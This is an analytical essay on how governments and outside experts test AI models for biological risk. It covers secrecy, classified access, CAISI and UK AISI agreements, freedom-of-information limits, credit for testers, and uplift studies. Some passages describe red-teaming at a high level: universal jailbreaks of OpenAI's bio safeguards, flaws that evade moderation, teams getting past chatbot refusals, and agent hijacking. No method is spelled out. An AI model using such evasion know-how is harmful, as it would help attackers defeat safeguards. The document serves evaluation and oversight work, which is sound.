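Developers now have some cleared staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises cleared engineers to help the government use the company's models in classified environments, with cleared safety researchers also involved. The agreement covers military use, not biological testing, but a cleared researcher could in principle hear an official explain why an answer is dangerous. She couldn't repeat the explanation to the uncleared colleagues who train the model, so she would have to give them an instruction they could follow without knowing the reason.

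Several companies' models already run on classified systems. The Pentagon widely used Claude on classified and unclassified networks, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI became the second company to win approval for use in classified settings in February 2026.

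The national laboratories have also gained suitable computers. Werner (2025), in *Los Alamos Puts OpenAI Models to Work on Venado Supercomputer*, describes OpenAI's reasoning models running on a classified machine that Los Alamos shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret and Restricted Data, again with Amazon Web Services. These facilities make classified tests easier to run, but they aren't evidence that anyone uses them for biology tests.

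A model on a classified network may also be the wrong version for red-teaming. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War rules out giving it a model without guardrails, which excludes the helpful-only version that testers want. By contrast, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology over six months, after the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The dispute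 over military contracts had put NNSA's nuclear testing partnership with the company in doubt.

Some contact continued after the ban. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April. The agency's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the AI Security Institute, so an institute can give intelligence staff access to a developer's model as well as test models itself.

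### Export control on an entire model

Export controls usually apply to particular technical data, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to whole models by nationality. It ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) describes the order as suspending exports to all destinations and all foreign nationals.

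Anthropic complied by disabling the models for every customer, probably because it had no reliable way to establish each user's nationality, though AP doesn't give the reason. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order. They argued that the models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order deprived defenders of useful tools.

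The order arose from a potential security issue, and neither news report links it to biology. But a restriction on all foreign nationals would, on its face, cover most of the AI Security Institute's staff and any foreign biologist at an American evaluator. Neither report mentions an exemption for testers. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. The two policies could conflict if the government wants more outside testing but bars many of the available experts from using the model.

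### The security case and the scientists' complaint

Officials have good reasons to keep some test material secret. A question based on an informant's report could expose the informant. Feedback on a model's answers can also do harm. If a model suggests ten ways to produce a biological agent and an official tells the developer that the seventh would work, anyone who steals the developer's notes will know which one to try. A developer's promise of confidentiality offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service.

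But secrecy also makes it hard to correct a misleading summary. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official later told AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The agency declined to comment. The two accounts differ on whether the model got in, and there is no public report to check them against. A frightening claim about biology could circulate in the same way.

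Scientists have good reason to object when secrecy extends beyond intelligence to ordinary biology, because other biologists can't find the errors in a test they can't read, and a small cleared group may share the same blind spots. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in *Re*, SecureBio's advice to NIST, recommended red teamers with widely varying expertise and skill. A clearance requirement would make such a group much harder to assemble. Esvelt and his colleagues accepted that some tests, such as rebuilding a virus's genome, might need a secure environment, but they didn't ask for clearances. Securing the computers protects the results without excluding every foreign scientist.

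They also suggested proxy tests, which use a harmless task in place of a dangerous one. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, for example, ask models about engineering harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 scored 45% on them, and SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. But Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence, because nobody knew what score would show that a model could help design a weapon.

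## What government institutes publish about biological tests

A government institute can keep a finding about biology unpublished even when nobody has classified it. The institute usually gets the model from its developer under a voluntary agreement, and freedom-of-information laws exempt companies' secrets. The American institute, CAISI, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British one, UK AISI, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025.

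### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for receiving major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement doesn't mention publishing results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute probably could not have forced either company to hand over its next model.

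CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST added that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs".

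Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, so outsiders can't check whether a developer has the right to approve the government's reports or only to protect its own secrets. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and officials did not immediately explain why.

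OpenAI describes its agreement with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as voluntary too. AISI has set out what it wants from developers, including permission to retrain a model, regular discussions with their technical staff and the results of their own tests. But it presents these as conditions for good testing, not as things it can demand.

### Cooperative research agreements and freedom of information

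American agencies can also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a government laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project. The partner may contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the partner.

The governing statute, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), bars the agency from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. The agency may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as either kind of information had the partner supplied them. This protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

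The protection for results fills a gap in the Act's ordinary exemption for business secrets, which covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. If CAISI runs its own biology questions on a model and calculates a score, a requester could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because the government produced the score itself. Under a CRADA, the agency could withhold the score even if that argument succeeded.

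However, the five-year protection is optional and depends on commercial sensitivity, so danger alone is not enough. A score that reveals the strength of an unreleased model would be fairly easy to defend as commercially sensitive. The argument would be weaker after launch, since any customer could try similar questions. The statute also allows up to 30 years of protection for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology, but that is still a commercial test.

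It isn't clear that any of this applies to the developers' agreements. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) confirms the five-year limit for NIST's partnerships in general. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, and NIST calls the 2026 ones simply "agreements". By contrast, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* uses the CRADA label for an agreement with a non-profit that builds software for secure computation. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the developers' agreements aren't CRADAs. Without a CRADA, CAISI could still rely on the ordinary exemptions for classified material, confidential business information and internal deliberations.

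A CRADA might be good for publication in other respects. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), a general template, gives each side 30 days to check that the other's proposed publications don't inadvertently reveal proprietary information or an unpatented invention. Nothing in the clause lets a company reject a conclusion it dislikes. Both sides may use the project's data for their own purposes, subject to their other obligations. The template also preserves federal employees' rights to communicate with Congress and to report a substantial and specific danger to public health, which is much more protection than a virologist has under OpenAI's supplier terms.

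Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, or immediately if they can't settle a dispute. A developer that loses an argument about publication can therefore decline to supply the next model. The 30-day review period is also a problem, because a review that starts after a short pre-release test would probably finish after the launch. The parties can change any of these terms in an appendix, so a CRADA with an AI developer might have quite different terms.

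Government disclosure about AI testing can be slow. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked several agencies for records about the government's new voluntary framework for testing AI models, then sued. By 1 September no agency had produced any records, and three had missed the deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026). The government released 132 pages two weeks later. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A request for the results of a biological test, rather than for the testing framework, would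 probably meet more objections, because the developer could claim commercial harm and officials could cite security.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act has comparable exceptions for information received in confidence and for disclosures that would harm commercial interests or national security. Officials who rely on commercial harm must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure, so a requester can at least argue that safety favours release.

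### From unnamed models to named ones

UK AISI published its first results in May 2024. They covered four unnamed large language models from major companies. As with David Relman's unnamed chatbot, readers couldn't tell which company to hold responsible for the results.

Later that year the UK and US institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Because the reports named the models, readers could compare them with the companies' own accounts. Both companies had already signed memoranda with the US institute, so such agreements evidently did not rule out a government report on a named model.

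In 2025 both institutes tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US institute examined cyber and biological capabilities, and that the UK institute examined those as well as chemical and autonomous capabilities and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI also said that its model reports may present outside findings as excerpts agreed with the evaluator, or as OpenAI's own summary, which it shows to the evaluator before release. In either case OpenAI has the final say over what the report contains.

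That arrangement is reasonable for a company's own document, but when there is no separate government report, readers see a public body's finding only in a form the company accepted. They can't tell whether the institute would have added a caveat or led with a different result.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of then-unreleased models. NIST didn't list them in its announcement or say how many dealt with biology. One biological finding from that year became public only through OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, which gave CAISI's reassuring comparison with an unreleased version of GPT-5.

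CAISI then stopped publishing its reports. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026, reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally and that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement.

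The executive order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The halt was reportedly broader and covered CAISI's model assessments in general, so it would also have stopped a report on biology.

It also came at an awkward time. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk, which requires extra safeguards. American readers could not expect CAISI to publish the government's own assessment. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

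### OpenAI's account of the British safeguard tests

Some of the most detailed public information about an institute's biological work comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the British institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The collaboration was ongoing and not tied to any one launch.

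UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to more training for its classifiers. One group of flaws let harmful material get into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Testers can easily miss such flaws if they only check whether the model refuses, which is a good argument for testing the whole product.

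OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban.

This evidence is useful but not entirely flattering, since it implies that the testers could still find universal attacks late in the process. But OpenAI had disabled account bans during the tests, so the flags show that an attacker would have been visible, but not how quickly OpenAI would have acted or whether the attacker could have continued with new accounts. Conversely, the testers had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack, so their success overstates how easy an attack would be.

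OpenAI doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks there were, how long each one took, or how many still worked when GPT-5 launched. It also doesn't describe the biological answers that the attacks produced. The risk of misuse would justify leaving out those answers, but not the number of reported flaws still unfixed at launch, unless publishing that number would have encouraged attackers.

OpenAI reports less about CAISI's biological work. It had worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but the post contains no biological result from that work. A later OpenAI post, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological safeguards with concrete improvements but does not list them.

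### Whether cyber results get more publicity

People who follow UK AISI sometimes claim that it publishes far more about cyber tests than about biological ones. Readers can compare the detail in each field to a small extent in OpenAI's September 2025 post, although CAISI ran the cyber tests it describes.

| | CAISI's security tests of ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI's tests of biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
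| What testers found | Two new vulnerabilities | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| What an attacker could do | Control computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites | Evade moderation; the biological consequences are not described |
| Success rate | About 50% for the full attack | Not given |
| Repair | Within one business day | Several kinds of fix, without dates or a full count |

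The cyber column is much more informative. CAISI first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, then found a way to combine them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. OpenAI could describe all this because it had already repaired the software, but a biological protocol would still be dangerous after such a repair.

However, this explains only part of the difference. A failed moderation filter is also a software problem, and OpenAI could have given a success rate for the attacks on it without publishing any biological details. The post doesn't make clear whether OpenAI worried that similar attacks would work on other products or simply preferred a tidier story.

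The comparison supports the claim about detail in one company's account, but it can't show that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more on cyber overall. That would require counting the institute's own reports by subject. Even a count could mislead, because one thorough biological report may be more useful than several short posts on hacking. AISI lists chemical and biological misuse alongside cyberattacks as priorities, so a gap in its published work would not show that it does less biological testing.

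### Models from companies without an agreement

There is better evidence that CAISI speaks more freely about companies that have signed no agreements with it. It has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In his June 2026 letter, released by his office, Senator Ted Budd credited CAISI with a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and with publishing research on security vulnerabilities.

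CAISI handled its American partners differently in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short announcement that CAISI had identified security issues in both companies' systems, and it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The announcement doesn't mention biology, although OpenAI's post contains a long passage about the British biological tests.

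The US institute put its name to joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 after both developers had signed agreements, so the agreements did not prevent it from publishing those reports. Both date from the previous administration, and the institute's later reticence may be due more to the change of government than to the agreements.

The frankness about Chinese models also has other explanations. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so CAISI can test them without permission and has no early access to lose. It also holds none of the company's secrets under a confidentiality agreement. And an unflattering result suits an administration that wants to promote American AI. Budd praised the comparisons in a passage about maintaining American leadership. A released American model that CAISI examined through an ordinary account would test the claim better, because early access would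 not be a factor but political considerations would remain.

### The dilemma of voluntary access

An institute that publishes a damaging biological result against a developer's wishes may not get the developer's next model, but if it withholds the result, the public has to trust a test whose outcome they can't see. UK AISI has said that it wants to verify companies' claims independently, and so support public confidence, while also being a "constructive partner" to the same companies. It acknowledged that it still had to work out with them how much information to share.

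Keeping results private for a while can be useful because it gives the developer time to fix a weakness, as OpenAI did between rounds of the British tests. A government also learns from private results and can prepare for a risk without announcing it.

The drawback is that outsiders can't tell effective private pressure from no pressure. If a developer launches a model after an institute has warned about its biology, the public may see only a sentence in the model report saying that the institute tested it. The institute's name then reassures people more than its findings would have. The CRADA template forbids either side to imply that the agreement is an endorsement, but readers can still infer one.

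None of the cases above involves a developer withdrawing access because an institute published something. The threat of withdrawal is inferred from the voluntary terms, and companies have reasons to keep providing access. They get free expertise on national security and can point to government testing when critics call for regulation. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI. In June 2026 it was one of several companies that talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

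In that case the order to stop publishing came from the White House. Officials close to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted security agencies to have more influence over model evaluation, which is understandable when a model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Analysts told the newspaper that public findings would probably end if those agencies took more control. Other advisers worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new products.

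Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes, and that the administration has been able to sideline CAISI. It cites the halt on publication and the removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. A government can evidently stop its own institute from publishing, even when the institute is independent of the companies it tests.

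The institutes could reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance on a few facts that they will always publish, such as the model's name, the test dates and whether biology was included. They could also publish the level that a biological test reached in a system like UK AISI's pilot, which starts with quick automated tests and moves to manual work, then to full expert red teaming, if the results are concerning or surprising. This would not reveal the test protocol, but a developer might object because readers could infer that something had worried the testers. The Canadian institute's case for selective disclosure, which UK AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), would allow this kind of partial report.

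Institutes can also test products after launch through ordinary accounts, without the developer's cooperation. They would lose access to the helpful-only version and the company's engineers, so they might mistake a model's refusal for an inability to answer. A law requiring developers to provide that access would solve this problem, but it would also need to protect the institutes' right to publish, or officials could still order them to withhold their results.

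## Credit, authorship and the use of experts' names

A scientist's name in a model report can reassure readers much as a government institute's name does, even if she was alarmed by what she found. Arguments about credit often confuse four things. Ownership is the legal right to control the prompts, data and text that a tester produced. Authorship is public responsibility for a paper. An acknowledgement records that someone helped, and endorsement means agreeing with what the company concluded or did. A virologist could write most of a developer's biological assessment, own none of it, be named only in the acknowledgements, and think that the model should never have gone on sale.

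### Who owns a tester's work

Under US copyright law, a company automatically owns what its employees write as part of their jobs. It usually doesn't own what an outside contractor writes unless she signs her rights over, so companies often put an assignment clause in the contract. Some of OpenAI's contracts probably contain one, since the company offers to license work back to testers.

If a virologist assigns the rights to 40 prompts and a ten-page report to a developer, the developer can edit the report, publish parts of it under its own name and run the prompts on its next model without asking her. She needs a licence to try the same prompts on a competitor's model. OpenAI's licence covers only noncommercial uses, so she couldn't reuse the prompts for a paying client.

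Copyright doesn't cover facts, so nobody can own the finding that a model solved a particular laboratory problem. Assigning the copyright in her report wouldn't by itself stop an expert from describing the finding in new words. The confidentiality clause stops her until the developer publishes the finding. Even then, she would need permission to reprint the report.

An assignment clause may also conflict with a professor's existing obligations, because many universities claim some of what their staff invent or create. She may need the university's agreement before she signs.

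The law does little to guarantee an expert a credit. American writers have no general right to be named on text they have signed over. British writers have this right, but they must assert it, and a contract can include a waiver. The three excerpts from OpenAI's contracts neither promise testers a credit nor limit how the company may use their names, though the full contracts may do both.

### How a contributor becomes an author

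A scientist who signs over copyright can still be an author. Researchers routinely transfer copyright to a journal and keep their names on the paper. Authorship depends on what they did. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many biomedical journals follow, expects an author to have made a substantial contribution to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work.

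A tester who designed the prompts and judged the answers has probably made a substantial contribution. The editors' committee tells researchers to give everyone who made such a contribution the chance to revise and approve the draft, but it has no authority over model reports, which companies publish themselves. An assignment clause therefore affects authorship indirectly, by letting the company write up the work without involving her or showing her the draft.

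Critics can also direct their questions to a named author. In December 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, described to a US Senate forum the work of his biosecurity consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which Anthropic had hired to red-team its models. According to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), his staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers vary. One team member, who had been a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common problems with that virus about as well as a postdoc.

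That finding depends almost entirely on one scientist's judgement, and Casagrande named neither the scientist nor the virus. He had good reason not to name the virus, but without the scientist's name, other virologists could raise their doubts only with him, not with the person who had read the answers. He also didn't name the more than 20 biosecurity experts whose opinions helped Gryphon decide which kinds of misuse Anthropic should train its models not to assist.

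Benchmark papers differ in how they credit the people who write their questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a general benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, offered co-authorship to people whose questions it accepted, and the paper credits close to a thousand contributors. Its organisers didn't accept questions about weapons, so they had little reason to worry about linking a named person to a dangerous question. The paper on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has nine authors, although 57 virologists helped write the questions. An ordinary explanation for this difference is that journals often expect more from an author than writing a few questions. The danger of linking people to hazardous questions doesn't explain it very well, because a list of contributors needn't show who wrote which question.

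### Acknowledgement without endorsement

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 thanked about 40 outside testers by name and said that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans or policies. OpenAI had worked with more than 50 experts, so some presumably went unnamed.

A committee of medical editors advises authors to get written permission from everyone they thank, because readers may assume that those people agree with the paper. OpenAI's disclaimer prevents that assumption, but it doesn't show what any tester did think. The list gives only the testers' names, so readers can't tell from it who tested biology or whether anyone objected to the release.

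More recent documents tend to credit organisations. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 credits SecureBio and CAISI, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 names Deloitte and SecureBio. OpenAI's 2025 account of outside testing also names several organisations, but it refers to the biologists who probed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 only as "a panel of subject-matter experts", without giving their number or specialities. OpenAI used the panel's scores in its overall assessment of both models before launch.

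Naming an organisation has some advantages. If SecureBio thinks a developer has misrepresented its findings, it can press for a correction, whereas a contracted expert would have to do so alone. SecureBio may need the developer's approval before it publishes its own report, but it will probably still exist when the scientist who ran the test has changed jobs. An unnamed panel member can't easily be cited as a supporter of the launch, but to object to the company's summary she would first have to reveal that she was on the panel.

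Readers often need to know an expert's qualifications more than her name. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the people who graded a model's answers, report how much the graders agreed, and explain how they recruited any experts whose scores they compare with the model's. They also ask developers to report any notable disagreements over what the results mean. They wrote these rules for benchmarks, but a developer could easily apply them to an expert panel. A report could then state, for example, that two of nine virologists thought the model more dangerous than the company did, without naming any of the nine. In a small field, even a short description may identify someone, so the panel members should see it before the report is published.

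McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show an independent body, such as a government institute, any details too sensitive to print, and publish a statement from that body. The statement attaches the body's name to a specific claim, which a general acknowledgement or a review of unclear scope does not do. In September 2026 Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, commented on an Anthropic report in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which said he had reviewed the report before its release. Readers who see a respected name may not notice that reviewing a company's report is different from checking the conversations behind it.

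### Why credit matters, and why some experts avoid it

Academics get jobs, promotions and grants largely because of their publications. Papers even record who shared lead authorship. A month of confidential testing adds no publications to an academic's record. A fee may be enough for a consultant or a senior professor, but a postdoc applying for jobs may need a paper more.

Companies that supply experts need credit too. Gryphon Scientific advertised its experience of red teaming "a variety of popular LLMs" when it looked for partners in BENGAL, a US intelligence research programme on the weaknesses of language models. It mentioned work for "corporations developing LLMs" but didn't name them or give any results, so potential partners couldn't tell how well it had done the work.

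Names also help readers judge a person's interests. Esvelt's *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), a set of slides on a California Assembly committee's website, begins with his own papers on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. He labels them "Personal history/bias". He also states that he is speaking in a personal capacity and not for his employer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Without such a statement, an affiliation after a scientist's name can look like the university's endorsement. Contracted experts could make the same statement in a model report.

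Some experts don't want to be named. The Midwestern scientist who told the New York Times about Google's Deep Research feared professional reprisal, though the report, as reprinted in The Star, doesn't specify from whom. It could plausibly come from other biologists. Many rely on AI tools and worry that alarm about weapons will bring restrictions, and 174 academics had signed a letter arguing that the benefits of AI in their research far outweigh the potential for harm. The newspaper describes Esvelt, who speaks openly, as "something of a Cassandra" in his field, a reputation that a scientist without a permanent job might not want.

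His anonymity was less of a problem for readers than it would have been in a model report. He thought the protocol he received contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Readers can't look up his qualifications, but the reporters knew who he was. They also named the product, so Google had to respond, and it said its newest models would no longer answer the request. When a model report relies on unnamed experts, the company that vouches for them has usually chosen them, may have paid them, and wants to sell the model.

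Experts may have other reasons for not wanting to be named. Someone known to have seen how an unreleased model answers weapons questions could attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. Some may not want colleagues to associate them with a particular AI company, or may object to how it uses its models. These motives are plausible, but the scientists discussed here haven't given them in public.

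An expert who is happy to be named still can't always name her colleagues. OpenAI's contract calls testers "suppliers" and defines information about its suppliers as confidential. To thank another contracted expert in a paper on her work, she would probably need the company's permission as well as the colleague's.

### The box at the White House

In the spring of 2023, someone took a box of test tubes into a government building beside the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients for a dangerous pathogen, including synthetic DNA, and a chatbot had explained what to get. The demonstration became one of the best-known stories about AI and biological weapons, but the two main accounts centre on different scientists.

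Bloomberg's 2024 podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* is about Casagrande. It describes how Anthropic hired him to test Claude and his team spent more than 150 hours on the work. The results worried him enough to prepare the box, which he called a stunt. In 2026, The New York Times described the stunt as something Esvelt "helped craft".

| | Bloomberg | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
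| Who questioned the chatbot | Casagrande's team | Esvelt |
| Which chatbot supplied the recipe | Not stated, though the episode concentrates on Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who prepared the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who took it to the meeting | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague |
| Who is missing from the story | Esvelt | Casagrande |

Casagrande was probably the unnamed colleague, and the two men may well have planned the demonstration together. Neither news organisation reports this, but it would resolve many of the conflicts in the table. We still wouldn't know who questioned the chatbot or who filled the tubes. Bloomberg's reporter first heard about the briefing from officials who were there. They could see who was carrying the box but would have had to rely on his account of how it was made. The Times probably got its version from Esvelt, who would know whether he had packed the box himself.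 Its account is therefore somewhat better evidence of who prepared the box, while Bloomberg's is somewhat better evidence of who delivered it.

The confusion also makes it unclear which company should answer for the recipe. An Anthropic founder told Bloomberg that the company had made changes to address the weaknesses Casagrande's team found. If the recipe came from ChatGPT, changes to Claude would not have stopped ChatGPT from providing it. Nearly three years after the demonstration, the Times tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, and the chatbot discussed details of the same virus.

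Later accounts have mostly repeated only one expert's part of the story. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with Casagrande entering the White House grounds with a dozen test tubes and a recipe that a chatbot "had given him". MIT's Media Lab, where Esvelt works, has reproduced the passages about him from Dance's Times report, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my best 11,600-word guess*, opens by crediting Casagrande alone. It then quotes the Times on the chats that Esvelt thought too dangerous to share, but replaces his name with "an expert".

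Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's account of the warning to government in July 2023. He told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed officials on its biological assessment and that all of them "found the results disquieting", as Fox News reported, though he may have meant other meetings.

Secrecy probably contributed to the muddle. Casagrande told the Senate forum that his statement summarised "what can be shared publicly", and he mentioned neither the box nor Esvelt in it. But no source shows a contract prevented either man from describing the other's part. Casagrande may have thought a stunt didn't belong in a formal statement, and the Times may have left out the colleague's name to save space.

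Esvelt's other work from the same period shows how much clearer the credit could have been. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) dealt with much the same danger. It lists five authors with their affiliations, and gives Esvelt's email address for anyone who wants to dispute it. Many journals also print a short statement of what each author did. For the box, such a statement would only have needed to record who questioned which chatbot, who bought the ingredients, who filled the tubes and who gave the briefing, and it could have left out the name of the virus.

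## What the main studies published and what they withheld

Casagrande's team spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's models in 2023, but his statement to the Senate forum contains no scores, prompts or model names. Companies and outside researchers have since published several larger studies of whether chatbots help people with biological work. Their main results range from no measurable effect to a 2.5-fold improvement, largely because they measured different things.

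### Studies from 2023 and 2024

Casagrande described an experiment in which Gryphon Scientific tested whether models were getting better at answering dangerous questions. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, including to versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse. Casagrande did not report the size of the difference, although a graph of correct answers over time would have been useful to readers and of little help to an attacker.

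He also explained why red teaming alone couldn't show how dangerous the models were. An expert can confirm that an answer is accurate, but it takes an uplift study to check whether a malicious person could have found the same answer with a search engine.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-teaming study for RAND, a research organisation. Walsh (2024), who criticised the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says 15 teams of three each planned an attack on paper with one of four aims. Every team had internet access. For each aim, one team could also use a chatbot, and another could use a different one. The evaluators thought none of the plans was likely to succeed, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

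RAND didn't name either chatbot, so nobody could repeat the exercise on the same models or check whether later versions did better. Preventing misuse is a weak reason to withhold the names. If neither chatbot helped, naming them would not have helped an attacker find a useful tool, although it might have shown which one had weaker safeguards.

Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through the study RAND added a "black cell", a team very experienced with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. But this was a single team, and according to Walsh its members were also good at interpreting academic literature, so it's impossible to tell from the result which skill helped.

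RAND wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger claim from the January 2024 publication and its press release, that large language models "do not increase the risk". He objected that the exercise had tested only planning. The exercise was also too small to support the stronger claim, since with about four teams on each chatbot it could easily miss a real effect.

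The other trial from that month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had more participants. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon set five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

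GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts had a research version that didn't refuse requests, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI described the overall effect as "at most a mild uplift" and not statistically significant.

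That last finding depended on the statistical method. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for up to 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, a difference would count only if chance alone would produce it no more than about once in 1,000 trials, instead of the usual once in 20. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without a correction.

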